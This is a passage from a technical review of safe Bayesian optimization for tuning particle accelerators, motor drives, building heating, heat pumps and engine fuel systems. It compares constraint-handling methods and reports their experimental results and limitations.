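In their 2022 study, Kirschner and colleagues tested the method on HIPA, where lost beam has immediate consequences. They tuned quadrupoles, magnets that focus the beam, in an early section where the protons still have little energy. Each magnet's current could vary by 2 A in either direction. The goal was to minimize a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings from around the machine.

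The limits covered 224 signals that could trigger an interlock, mostly from loss monitors and from current and temperature sensors on the collimators, which trim the beam. Each signal became a constraint:

g = (signal − limit) / limit ≤ 0

A value of −1 means no signal, and 0 means the signal is at its limit. For signals with a warning level below the interlock level, Kirschner and colleagues used the warning level as the limit.

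The signal closest to its limit determines how far the search may move. The GP had a lengthscale of 0.2, a confidence width of only 1 and a margin of 0.1. Before any data, it predicted 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. If a nearly noise-free first measurement puts a signal at half its limit (g = −0.5), the pessimistic prediction stays below −0.1 up to a distance of about 0.06, or 0.24 A for a single magnet. If the signal is at 80% of its limit, the distance shrinks to about 0.015, or 0.06 A.

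The first tests used five magnets and, to protect the machine, a beam of 100 µA, about a twentieth of the normal current. Kirschner and colleagues detuned the magnets to give every method the same poor starting point. They also tested CMA-ES, a widely used method that draws random trials around its current best estimate and adapts their spread. Later tests used all 16 quadrupoles of the section at the full current of about 1,930 µA, with no detuning.

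| Test | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low intensity, 5 magnets | Nelder-Mead | Limit passed at steps 2–4, interlock at step 12 |
| | LineBO without constraints | Interlock at step 19 |
| | CMA-ES | Limit passed at step 12, no interlock |
| | Safe LineBO variants | No interlock |
| Full intensity, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | Interlock, run ended after 50 steps |
| | Safe LineBO, one magnet at a time, with step limit | Interlock, run ended after 110 steps |
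| | Safe LineBO, estimated best direction, with step limit | Two complete runs, no interlock |

Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES could exceed many of the limits without stopping the beam because these were only warning levels. Exceeding them still violated the constraints, since the warning levels were the declared limits. The size of the violations that triggered interlocks is unknown because the protection system cut the beam before the machine recorded a measurement.

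The low-intensity comparison between LineBO with and without constraints is the most informative, because both variants choose their trials in much the same way and only the one without the safety test stopped the machine. The evidence at full intensity is weaker. Of the three runs with the safety test, only the coordinate-wise run ended in an interlock, and if all three had been equally risky, a single interlock would have fallen on that run a third of the time. The results are therefore little evidence of whether following the estimated direction is safer than moving one magnet at a time.

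### The merged constraint

Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the configuration of the full-intensity tests was at fault. Those tests used an earlier setup of the algorithm. To save computing time, it gave the GP only the highest of the 224 normalized signals after each trial, instead of modeling each signal separately. It also had no safety margin.

The maximum of several smooth functions can have sharp bends that violate the kernel's smoothness assumptions. For example, suppose that signal A stays at −0.3 along a line, while signal B starts at −0.9 and rises by 0.06 for every 0.01 that the setting moves. Signal B overtakes A at a distance of 0.10 and reaches the limit of 0 at 0.15. A GP fitted only to the maximum gets a constant −0.3 up to a distance of 0.10, so its data give no sign of the coming rise. A separate GP for signal B would have revealed the rise in the first few trials.

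The other possible cause is noise. The GP predicts a signal's average, but a single high reading is enough to trigger an interlock. Without a margin, the search may settle where the average is barely below the limit and ordinary fluctuations cross it.

For such cases, Kirschner and colleagues recommend a larger margin and shorter lengthscales. They had used similarly conservative settings in the low-intensity tests, which tuned five magnets and modeled each of the 224 signals separately. The 16-magnet runs used 20 times the current and combined all 224 signals into a single limit. The paper reports no full-intensity run with the recommended changes.

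The 2022 study also included another test at SwissFEL, this time with 16 loss monitors, again merged into one constraint. The settings were target positions for the beam, numbering 10 according to the text and 24 according to a figure caption. Kirschner and colleagues observed no losses during the optimization, so the test shows that the method can tune the machine but did not challenge the safety limit.

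### Performance and time per step

In the low-intensity tests at HIPA, CMA-ES and all the safe variants reduced the weighted loss to about the same final level. The step-limited variant with estimated directions reached that level fastest. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that it matched or outperformed both CMA-ES and the loss level that human operators achieve, but they do not report a side-by-side trial with operators. At SwissFEL, CMA-ES, the safe method with a step limit, and the safe method without one reached similar pulse energies. The version without a step limit often produced much weaker pulses during tuning, which would disturb scientists using the X-rays at the time.

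The safety test is slow to compute. With 224 constraints, choosing a trial took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for LineBO without constraints and 0.0004 seconds for CMA-ES. Kirschner and colleagues expect large speedups from sharing one kernel matrix across all the constraints and from doing part of the calculation while the machine settles.

The step limit recovers some of this time. The coordinate-wise variant without a step limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish as the step-limited variant with estimated directions, because the feedback loops needed longer to settle after large jumps. Near the optimum, CMA-ES spread its trials further apart because some combinations of magnet changes hardly affected the losses. Such large steps late in a run could violate a limit or destabilize the machine, with little left to gain.

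A step limit can in principle trap the search at a local optimum, but Kirschner and colleagues saw no loss of performance in their tests.

### Safe sets, penalties and step limits elsewhere

Accelerator researchers have since used several ways to avoid beam losses, many of which don't use a safe set. The review *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) describes a common alternative, which multiplies the expected value of a trial by the probability that it meets the constraints. This discourages risky trials without ruling them out. If one setting has an expected gain of 1 and a 99% chance of being safe, and another has an expected gain of 2 and a 70% chance, their scores are 0.99 and 1.4, so the method picks the second setting despite its 30% risk of a violation.

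According to the review, both approaches violate constraints mostly in the early steps, when the GP has little data. The coordinate-wise run at HIPA doesn't fit this pattern, since it triggered an interlock only after 110 steps. But with 16 magnets, a new search line can lead into a region with few measurements even late in a run.

Among the later tests, Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues (2023) used the method closest to SafeOpt. They applied safe Bayesian optimization to the controllers of the laser system that synchronizes the components of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. The review describes work on this system in simulation and on a laboratory setup, with up to ten controller settings. The safety limit was a maximum timing error, beyond which the lasers could lose their lock. An unsafe trial in the laboratory could therefore interrupt synchronization but could not cause a particle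 beam to hit anything.

At LANSCE, Williams and colleagues tested safe extremum seeking, which uses no GP. The method oscillates each magnet's strength slightly, at a different frequency for each magnet, and works out from the readings how each magnet affects performance and safety. If J is the quantity to minimize and h a safety measure that should stay above 0, the settings θ move, apart from the oscillation and a speed factor, according to

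dθ/dt = −∇J + (∇h / |∇h|²) max(∇h·∇J − ch, 0)

The first term improves performance. The second is zero as long as h falls no faster than the rate ch, where c is a constant chosen by the engineer. If h would fall faster, the second term slows it to that rate, so the settings change more slowly as they approach the limit. Because the slopes are estimated, the accompanying theorem guarantees that violations can be made as small as desired but does not rule them out.

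The hardware test adjusted three steering magnets near the start of the accelerator, with a limit of about 0.5 mA on the current hitting a collimator. The operators first detuned the magnets, and the algorithm then restored the original operating condition, with the collimator current ending close to the limit. Unlike SafeOpt, the method needs no safe starting point, because it is designed to bring an unsafe machine back towards safety. It continually adapts to drift but searches only locally. The test was a single demonstration, so it gives little evidence of how often or how far the method exceeds its limit.

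Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned three settings that control how particles enter the storage rings of SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, while it was taking data. Each run of 40 trials stayed in a small region whose width experienced operators had judged safe, and the next run moved the region to the best setting found. The tool also broke large changes into small steps. Its Gaussian process modelled only the injection efficiency, not the stray radiation that triggers a beam abort.

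The tool ran on four days in the electron ring and eight days in the positron ring, and no run caused a beam abort. The improvement was larger than normal fluctuations could plausibly explain on two of the electron ring days and four of the positron ring days. On one of those days, efficiency rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, which allowed the positron ring to store a record 1,700 mA. A trial took 40 to 60 seconds, far longer than a step at SwissFEL, so tuning many more settings this way would take a lot of machine time.

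Two accelerator tests from 2026 also ran without a modelled safe set. In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026) used a detailed simulation to set the focusing at the ISAC accelerator in Canada and left only the steering to Bayesian optimization. This split cut the number of trials by a factor of 4 to 6. Loss interlocks and limits on each device's range and rate of change protected the machine.

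In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) tuned seven settings of the electric fields that accelerate the beam. They ran step-limited Bayesian optimization for 50 iterations, then ordinary extremum seeking until the 200th. Losses fell by about 25%. They tested six versions, which differed in the data used to train the GP beforehand, and ran each version only once.

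The highest loss reading in the first phase was 5–6% above the starting level when the method used simulations or one week of machine records, and 23% above it with three months of records. Leon and colleagues conclude that drift makes data older than about a week unhelpful for this tuning task. Their method had no loss limit, and they write that practical use would need more attention to safety than step limits and fixed ranges provide.

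### Routine use

None of these papers describes a method with a modelled safe set in routine operation. The HIPA results come from dedicated experiments, and the SuperKEKB tool, which came closest to daily use, had no such model. Xu, Bründermann and colleagues describe the simplex method, also called Nelder-Mead, as the widely used approach in *Bayesian Optimization for SASE Tuning at the European XFEL*. Their ordinary Bayesian optimization performed about as well in preliminary tests, so performance alone gives operators little reason to switch.

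In their paper on the SwissFEL tests, Kirschner and colleagues blame the slow adoption of Bayesian optimization mainly on heavy computation and the difficulty of choosing the GP's settings. LineBO largely solved the computation problem, except when modelling hundreds of constraints. Choosing the settings was still difficult because they had to set the lengthscales by hand, and their attempts to learn them from initial scans were not yet satisfactory. They wanted a tool with at most one or two settings for an operator to adjust.

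## Tuning drives, motion axes and power electronics

Industrial motor axes are easier to experiment on than accelerators. They repeat the same short movement all day, a trial can take a few seconds, and the controller has only three to six gains worth tuning. But safe Bayesian optimization has to compete with existing tools. The precision axes in this section have a built-in automatic tuner that takes only about two minutes.

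### Cascaded control and the vibration limit

Most of these machines use cascaded control, in which the output of one control loop is the target for the next. The outer loop multiplies the position error by a gain K to get a desired speed. The middle loop compares this with the measured speed and computes the motor current. It has a proportional gain, which reacts to the present error, and an integral gain, which reacts to the error accumulated over time. The innermost loop sets the voltage that produces the current. Many axes also have feedforward gains, which act on the planned movement before any error arises.

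A higher K moves the axis to its target sooner, but the speed loop needs time to respond. If its time constant is τ, the position behaves like a weight on a damped spring, with a damping ratio of

ζ = 1 / (2√(Kτ))

Suppose τ is 5 ms. At K = 50 per second, ζ is 1 and the axis settles without overshooting. At K = 200 it overshoots by 16% of the step, and at K = 800 by 44%. Sensors and the current loop add further lags. With one extra lag of 1 ms, the axis becomes unstable above K = 1/0.005 + 1/0.001 = 1,200 per second, because each correction arrives so late that it adds to the error.

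To keep away from this point, the search needs a number that rises before the axis loses stability. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, obtained one from the vibration just after each movement. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and limited the highest peak in the speed error between 140 and 1,250 Hz:

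q(x) = max |F[speed error]| ≤ c

Here x is the set of gains and c is the limit. Like angular velocity on the quadrotor, vibration gives the GP a trend to learn from. For a simulated drive, the same researchers instead used the slope of a line through the successive peaks of the response. A positive slope means the oscillation is growing.

### Exploring only towards a goal

SafeOpt can spend many trials enlarging the safe set in directions that turn out to be useless. GoOSE, short for Goal-oriented Safe Exploration, enlarges the set only where an ordinary optimizer wants to go. König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, adapted it to machines whose operating conditions change. Their version works as follows:

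1. The program computes the usual safe set and a larger, optimistic set, which adds settings that might turn out to be safe.
2. An optimizer picks the setting in the optimistic set with the lowest optimistic prediction of the tracking error. This is the target.
3. If the target is in the safe set, the machine runs it.
4. Otherwise, the machine runs settings at the edge of the safe set, starting with the one closest to the target, until the target qualifies as safe or no remaining edge setting could help. In the second case, the optimizer picks a new target.

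An edge setting x is worth running for a target z if

l(x) + slope × distance(x, z) + ε ≤ c

where l(x) is the optimistic prediction of the vibration at x and ε is an allowance for noise. Suppose the limit is 1.0, l(x) is 0.4, the slope is 2 and ε is 0.1. A target 0.2 away gives 0.9, so the machine runs x. A target 0.3 away gives 1.1, so x cannot help. The original GoOSE needed a known bound on the slope, as SafeOpt did. König and colleagues replaced it with the GP's own estimate. A wrong estimate can waste trials or make the program give up on a good target, but it does not let unsafe settings through, because the machine still runs only settings that pass the pessimistic test.

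### A rotational drive under changing conditions

The 2021 experiments used a rotational axis drive, a component of machines for the semiconductor industry and biomedical engineering. The program tuned the position gain, the speed gain and the integral time constant to minimize the average tracking error, with limits on the highest peak in the torque's frequency spectrum and on the largest tracking error. The confidence width was 3, and the safe seed was a conservative controller that the experimenters assumed to be safe under all conditions.

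In the first test, König and colleagues changed a feedforward gain from 1 to four other values between 0.9 and 1.1, with 50 trials at each, and gave the program the current value as the context. The search had not converged after the first 50 trials, but at the last value it needed only 16. In the second test, they increased the friction by wrapping elastic bands around the axis. The program estimated the friction from the average torque and used the estimate as the context. The tracking error rose at first but returned to near its normal level within ten trials. When they restored the original friction, the program adapted almost immediately. Neither test had a constraint violation.

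These results depended on a very smooth model. The position gain could range from 5 to 50 and the model's lengthscale was 30, so the range was only 1.5 lengthscales wide and each good trial qualified a large part of it as safe. The program also reads the friction after each trial, so it uses the old value to choose the first trial after the friction changes.

König and colleagues repeated the feedforward test without giving the program the context. It kept using the controller that was best at the first context value. The tracking error was higher than necessary, and some trials exceeded a limit, mostly the one on tracking error. This was a mild test of safety because the feedforward gain has little effect on which controllers are stable.

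A change of load is more dangerous, but this was tested only in simulation. Doubling the drive's moment of inertia made aggressive gains safe. When the load returned to normal, the program without a context still classified those gains as safe and repeatedly broke both limits. The version with a context estimated from noise in the speed signal broke neither limit in ten repetitions.

### Comparison with the manufacturer's tuner

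Zagorowska and colleagues compared GoOSE with two versions of SafeOpt on a linear axis that can position an object to within 10 micrometres. They tuned the position gain, the two speed gains and the acceleration feedforward. One version of SafeOpt checked every point on a grid. Their new version used a numerical solver instead of a grid to look for the most informative safe setting. They evaluated each method's final controller at ten positions along the axis.

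| Method | Trials | Time | Average position error (manufacturer's tuner = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's tuner | – | 2 min | 100 |
| SafeOpt with a grid | 50, then stopped | 253 min | 260 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 min | 60 |
| Grid-free SafeOpt | 100 | 37 min | 44 |

The grid version took about 10 seconds per trial at first and 20 minutes by the time the researchers stopped it. After four hours, its controller was much worse than the one the built-in tuner finds in two minutes. Grid-free SafeOpt explored more widely than GoOSE and found a better controller, but took twice as long. The difference may be partly luck, since each method was run only once.

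Zagorowska and colleagues do not report how many hardware trials broke a limit, so the experiment is evidence about speed and accuracy rather than safety. In their simulations, the share of the parameter space that the GP classified as safe at the end ranged from 0.3% to 76%, depending only on how the program sampled starting points for its solver. The simulated drive and the four initial safe points were the same in each case.

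### Noise that depends on the gains

Some gains make an axis less repeatable, so the same movement gives a different error each time. A standard GP assumes the same noise everywhere and may therefore recommend a controller that is good on average but erratic. König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, extended GoOSE to avoid such controllers. Their method, RAGoOSE, repeats every trial ten times and fits a second GP to the variance between repetitions. It then minimizes

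average error + α × variance

where α sets how much the user dislikes variability. The safety test uses a third GP, for the vibration.

They tuned the same four gains on a linear axis from the same manufacturer. They used a hand-tuned controller as the seed and had set the vibration limit from a few earlier experiments. They ran one search with α = 0, which ignores the variance in the score, and one with α = 100. Each search ran 100 trials of ten movements without any violations.

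| | α = 0 | α = 100 | Manufacturer's tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (nm) | 2.46 | 2.54 | 4.99 |
| Standard deviation between repetitions (nm) | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.076 |

Both searches roughly halved the error, but their controllers were slightly less repeatable than the manufacturer's. Risk aversion made almost no difference to the final result. On the risk-averse score with α = 100, both controllers score 3.38, while the manufacturer's scores 5.57. König and colleagues explain that the most accurate gains on this axis also happen to have low noise. Setting α = 100 still steered the search away from noisy gains. In a simulation with strong noise added to part of the parameter range, it also led to a more repeatable final controller.

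With the repetitions, a trial took 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the 2021 version of GoOSE. The repetitions also improve safety less than one might expect, because the method still assumes constant noise in the vibration measurement. If aggressive gains make that measurement more erratic too, the safe set may be too large at those gains, where caution matters most.

In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) address this gap by deriving a high-probability bound on the noise from samples and building it into the GP's bounds. The method allows noise that varies with the setting and sometimes produces extreme values, but they tested it only on artificial functions and a simulated robot arm.

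### Adapting a semiconductor axis while it works

In a factory, step sizes and payloads can change from one movement to the next, so an adaptive controller has to choose gains without holding up the machine. König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, simplified GoOSE for this purpose. Instead of searching for useful settings at the edge of the safe set, they chose the GPs' starting values so that the optimizer goes there by itself. Before any data arrive, the predictions must satisfy two conditions at every setting:

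- vibration: μ + βσ > limit
- tracking error: μ − βσ ≤ lowest possible error

Under the first condition, the optimizer treats every untested setting as unsafe until nearby data show otherwise. Under the second, it rates unknown settings at least as highly as any measured so far, so it tends to search towards the edge of the safe set, where it has the least information. The researchers set these values from prior knowledge of the axis, whereas related methods learn them from earlier machines.

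The program tuned four gains, with step size and payload as contexts. In a first test of 135 trials, König and colleagues changed the payload between 0.4 and 2 kg every 15 trials. After three changes, the program found the best gains for the new payload almost at once. Its computing time per trial stayed constant, while the older GoOSE's kept growing.

A second run of 300 trials used random step sizes. The final gains tracked better than those from the manufacturer's tuner, and both sets kept within the vibration limit for every task in the comparison. König and colleagues also tested a more traditional method, which recorded the axis's behaviour at 1,900 combinations of gains and contexts and interpolated between the best ones. The gains from this method often broke the vibration limit. For a 6 mm step, between the recorded steps of 5 and 10 mm, they made the axis unstable and triggered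 the automatic emergency stop.

They attribute the failure to interpolation and to disturbances, which the table does not account for. Gains halfway between two safe controllers may be unsafe, and a table has no measure of uncertainty that could indicate this risk. The comparison covers only the final gains that each method chose. König and colleagues give no count of violations during the 300 search trials. They evidently expected that some might occur, because their program resumes learning after a violation.

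For continuous operation, the program computes the next gains while the axis moves. One variant works on several upcoming movements at once, but they must be specified in advance. The other keeps a table of the best gains for 171 combinations of step size and payload. It doesn't require the movements in advance, but it is slower, and in the test it took 75 seconds to add its first measurement to the GP. If no result is ready, the axis uses the fixed safe seed.

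### Motors and current controllers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned six gains on a permanent-magnet motor, two in the speed loop and two in each of two current loops. The loops affect one another, so the gains must be tuned together. Wang and colleagues argue that LineBO, the line-search method from the accelerator tests, may need hundreds or thousands of trials to do this, which is often too many for a physical control system.

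The SafeCtrlBO method uses an additive kernel, which treats the result as a sum of effects of single gains, pairs of gains and, optionally, larger groups. Suppose two controllers agree on five gains and differ by three lengthscales in the sixth. An ordinary squared-exponential kernel multiplies the similarities for each gain, so their results have a correlation of only 0.01. With an additive kernel of single-gain effects, the correlation is 0.84, so testing one controller reveals much more about the other.

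This efficiency comes from the strong assumption that the effects of individual gains simply add. If the machine has safely tried raising gain A alone and gain B alone, a GP with only single-gain effects can calculate the result of raising both. Without measurement noise, that prediction would have no uncertainty. If raising either gain alone is safe but raising both causes vibration, the GP will classify a dangerous combination as safe. Including pairwise effects reduces this risk but requires more data.

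The program also expands the safe set with less effort, by testing the most uncertain setting near its edge. Wang and colleagues prove how many such trials are enough to explore the region the search can safely reach, but the number is far too large for practical use. If the region is one lengthscale wide in each of six directions and the remaining uncertainty must be half the size of a single-gain effect, their formula gives 5⁶ = 15,625 trials. The safety guarantee has its own conditions and does not depend on running that many trials.

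On the motor, SafeCtrlBO reached good gains in fewer trials than other safe methods. Wang and colleagues distinguish hard limits, such as maximum current, from soft limits, such as minimum performance. They report no violations of the hard limit in the hardware tests, but this does not show that every trial was safe, because soft limits are declared limits too.

In power electronics, a similar controller adjusts an inverter's voltage to produce the desired current. *Towards a Scalable and Flexible Simulation and Testing Environment Toolbox* (2020) demonstrates SafeOpt on this task in a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network. The safety limit was a minimum performance score based on the square root of the control error. An error of 1% counts a tenth as much as an error of 100%, compared with a ten-thousandth under the usual squared error, so the score rewards removing small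 lasting errors. In one example, the safe region for the proportional gain was about 0.008 to 0.012 volts per ampere, so changing the gain by just over 20% from the middle of that range would have taken it outside the safe region.

### Tuning that tolerates violations

Other work on machine tools uses constrained Bayesian optimization, usually weighting a trial's expected improvement by its chance of meeting the limits.

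In their 2021 simulations, König and colleagues ran constrained optimization and GoOSE ten times each on the rotational drive. The two methods found equally good controllers. Constrained optimization typically needed 18 trials and GoOSE 35.5, but 27.8% of the constrained optimization trials broke a limit, some by a wide margin, while GoOSE had no violations. At a couple of seconds per trial, GoOSE's extra trials would add less than a minute.

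The 2023 simulations compared the same two methods with RAGoOSE on an artificial function, with 30 runs of 200 trials each. Constrained optimization broke the limit in 7.9% of trials, GoOSE in 0.07% and RAGoOSE in 0.03%. The two safe methods clearly broke it less often than constrained optimization, but they had only about four and two violations in 6,000 trials, too few to tell GoOSE and RAGoOSE apart.

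As a compromise, *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) proposes adding a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. A logarithmic penalty of −ln(1 − q/c), where q is the vibration level and c is its limit, is 0.7 at half the limit, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. König, Ozols and colleagues say the method reduces violations compared with ordinary constrained optimization, but it does not rule them out.

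Constrained optimization may bring its largest practical gains in planning a machine tool's path. In *Data-driven high-performance motion system optimization in practice*, Rupenyan, Bayanduryan-Levasgani and Khosravi (2026) applied it to a two-axis stage that follows a given contour, as a computer-controlled (CNC) cutting machine does. Before the stage moves, a planner based on model predictive control (MPC) computes the path by repeatedly using a model to plan a short way ahead. The optimization tuned how heavily the planner weights speed, accuracy and smoothness, and how far ahead it plans.

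On the real stage, tuning the planner with the position and speed gains fixed reduced the largest tracking error by 15% and the time for the path by 6%. In simulation, tuning the planner and the gains together cut the time by 8–23% and the largest error by a factor of 2.5 to 5, compared with tuning either alone.

Tolerating violations is more reasonable when tuning the planner than when tuning the gains. The planner already restricts the stage's speed and acceleration, so poorly chosen weights will probably produce a slow or inaccurate path, but poor gains can make the axis unstable. The larger improvements from joint tuning come from a simulation, where instability does no harm, so an engineer who wanted them on the real stage would have more reason to use a method with a safe set.

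## Buildings, engines and process equipment

A positioning axis finishes a trial in seconds, but a heated room needs about a day because it warms and cools slowly, so a search of 30 trials takes about a month. The weather also changes between trials, and experimenters cannot repeat a measurement under the same conditions at will, so the GP has to combine data from days with different weather. However, a bad trial usually does less damage than a drone crash. Poor heating gains leave people cold or wear out a valve, and some equipment can briefly exceed its limits without harm.

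Because trials are slow, researchers tend to turn to simulation. The main results below on room heating and cooling come from computer models, while the fuel-system and sensor tests used real hardware.

### Room heating with outdoor temperature as a context

*Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues, 2019) tuned the proportional and integral gains of a controller that adjusts a radiator valve. The experiment used a simulated room, modelled in a simulator from Siemens, which supplies such controllers. The room had 25 m² of floor and 4 m² of windows, and received heat from the sun, people and equipment. The simulation used weather measured in the Swiss city of Zug over 145 days, from 21 October 2016 to 14 March 2017. The program could change the gains once a day.

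Each day's cost was the average of four normalized quantities:

- the time the room took to warm up;
- the overshoot beyond the target temperature;
- the amount of valve movement;
- the size of the controller's output, which stands for energy use.

The first three also had safety limits. Fiducioso and colleagues set each limit so that 97.5% of historical values counted as safe. A controller that behaved as in the historical data would therefore break each limit on three or four days in such a season. Breaking a limit means an unusually uncomfortable day or unusually heavy valve wear.

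In cold weather the room loses more heat, but the heating system also sends hotter water to the radiator, so the same valve opening delivers more warmth. The stronger of these effects is hard to predict, so the program measured the outdoor temperature each morning and used it as the context, just as the quadrotor experiments used speed. Unlike speed, outdoor temperature can jump to a value for which the GP has no data. The search started from the gains that Siemens uses in practice, which perform adequately in most rooms.

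SafeOpt's rule for choosing trials explored so slowly that performance was still poor after a heating season. Fiducioso and colleagues instead chose the safe gains with the lowest optimistic cost, μ − 2σ. This rule never selects gains just to enlarge the safe set, so the set may never grow to include the best ones. In their simulation it did grow, and after 25 days it included the best gains, which were initially outside it.

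| Method | Median reduction in average cost over the season |
|---|---|
| Standard tuning rule applied to a fitted model | 13% |
| Bayesian optimization without context or limits | 24% |
| Bayesian optimization with context, without limits | 28% |
| Safe Bayesian optimization with context | 32% |

The 32% reduction is in the combined cost, relative to the Siemens gains. Energy use is only one of that cost's four parts, and the paper does not report an energy saving separately. It also does not report on how many days a limit was broken, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the safety test worked.

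The safe method had a better seasonal average than the otherwise similar method without limits because the latter tried some very poor gains early on. Both eventually found the same gains. As with pulse energy at SwissFEL, the limits overlapped with the quantity being optimized.

Fiducioso and colleagues first learned the kernel settings by applying random safe gains in different weather, then kept those settings fixed. In a real building, at one trial a day, this step alone could take weeks, and someone would have to know beforehand which gains were safe to try.

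### A budget for small violations

Air conditioners and heat pumps use vapour compression, in which a compressor squeezes a refrigerant that then carries heat from one place to another. If the refrigerant leaves the compressor too hot, oil breaks down and parts wear faster. Briefly exceeding the temperature limit by a degree or two does little harm. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) used this tolerance to speed up the search.

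Their method, violation-aware Bayesian optimization, gives the whole run a budget B. With a temperature limit of 331 K (58 °C), each trial costs

c = max(T − 331, 0)²

where T is the refrigerant temperature after the machine has settled. The costs of all trials together must not exceed B. A budget of 10 covers ten trials at 1 K above the limit, or a single trial at 3.2 K above it.

Before each trial, the program discards every setting that has more than a small probability ε of exceeding the allowed share of the remaining budget. From the rest, it picks the setting with the highest expected improvement, weighted as in ordinary constrained optimization. An ε of 0.26% per trial gives a 95% chance of keeping 20 trials within the budget. The predicted temperature must then be at least 2.8 standard deviations below the highest temperature the budget still permits.

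The search becomes more cautious as it uses up its budget. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 K and the program may use its entire remaining budget on one trial, as in the case study. With all 10 units left, it can accept a predicted temperature up to 0.4 K above the limit. A trial that runs 2 K too hot leaves 6 units, and the next prediction must then be at least 0.35 K below the limit. With no budget left, it must be at least 2.8 K below. These margins are valid only if the GP is accurate.

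Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated machine with 12,114 differential equations. The model's general behaviour had been checked against a real system, but they warn that its numbers do not represent any product. The program adjusted an expansion valve and two fan speeds to reduce power use. With a violation budget of 10, it cut power by about 9% from the most efficient safe starting point in 20 steps. It improved much faster than safe Bayesian optimization and slightly faster than ordinary constrained optimization, which exceeded the same budget more than tenfold, equivalent to a single trial more than 10 K above the limit. Doubling the budget to 20 brought little further benefit.

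The method also beat safe Bayesian optimization when its violation budget was zero, meaning it was not allowed to exceed the limit. Part of its advantage therefore came from how it chose trials. The comparison was with the quadrotor version of SafeOpt, which uses trials to enlarge the safe set. Fiducioso and colleagues found that this also used up trials in room heating. When an engineer is limited to 20 trials, enlarging the safe set only where improvement is expected may help more than tolerating violations.

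The budget also doesn't count temperature peaks that occur while the machine settles after a change. On real equipment, an engineer would have to limit these peaks separately.

### Heat pumps, engines and fuel cells

Khosravi, Eichler and colleagues (2019) proposed safe Bayesian optimization for a heat pump in a building energy system. The heat pump was in use, so the tuning was not supposed to interfere with its operation. A related paper, *Machine learning-based modeling and controller tuning of a heat pump* (2019), tested the approach on a neural network fitted to the plant's past measurements.

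*Data-Driven Adaptive Controller Parameterisation* (Schmid, 2020), a master's thesis presentation, describes an experiment that apparently used the real high-temperature heat pump at Empa, a Swiss research institute. The program tuned two controller gains to reduce temperature overshoot, with a safety limit of 81.25 °C. The plant allowed only two to four trials a day, so 30 trials would take 8 to 15 days. Safety concerns restricted the experiments further. Schmid reports strong improvements but doesn't give the number of safety violations.

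Schmid then trained another neural network on sensor data to imitate the heat pump and its controller. Researchers can test more gains, contexts and kernel settings on such a simulator than on the plant, and use the results to choose settings for later real trials. But the simulator learns from the plant's normal operation, so it is least reliable for unusual gains, which are the ones for which a safety test requires accurate predictions.

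Engine trials are short, but here too the evidence is partly simulated. In *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Vlaswinkel, Antunes and Willems (2025) tuned an experimental engine that burns diesel together with an ethanol blend, with limits on peak cylinder pressure, the rate of pressure rise and the variation between combustion cycles. On a simulated engine, for which they could compute the true optimum, the program had found settings whose efficiency was within 0.017% of that optimum after 64.4 seconds.

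*Voltage Regulation in Polymer Electrolyte Fuel Cell Systems* (2024) combines GPs with model predictive control to hold a fuel cell's voltage steady while keeping the hydrogen pressure below a limit. This experiment also used a detailed simulation instead of a real fuel cell. The researchers collected the training data by spreading the inputs evenly over their ranges, without restricting them to a safe set. On real hardware, collecting data this way could push the pressure past its limit.

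Published tests of safe Bayesian optimization on real chemical reactors or distillation columns are hard to find. The slow heat pump experiment comes closest, but it lacks the figures needed to judge its safety.

### Learning a model instead of an optimum

Engineers often need an accurate model of a machine more than they need its best setting. Car companies, for example, use models to replace some prototype vehicles and to design controllers. *Safe active learning* collects the data for such a model while avoiding dangerous measurements. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) presents a version for systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines.

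The method uses two GPs. One predicts the quantity of interest, f, and the other predicts a safety margin, g, which is positive at safe settings. The next measurement is the setting x that

maximizes σ_f(x), subject to P(g(x) ≥ 0) ≥ p

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the first GP and p is the required probability of safety, which plays the role of the confidence width. Unlike SafeOpt, the method does not care whether a setting performs well. It goes wherever the model knows least, which often means the edge of the safe set.

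### The fuel system of a car

Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, tested the method on a car with a 1.4-litre petrol engine. In such a car, a pump driven by the engine forces fuel into a pipe called the rail, which feeds the injectors. The model had to predict the rail pressure from the engine speed and the volume of fuel per pump stroke. The wrong combination can raise the pressure to a damaging level, so the safety margin was

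g = 1 − pressure / maximum pressure

Both GPs thus learned from the same pressure readings. They needed different treatment because a poor estimate of f wastes measurements, while an overconfident estimate of g leads to unsafe ones.

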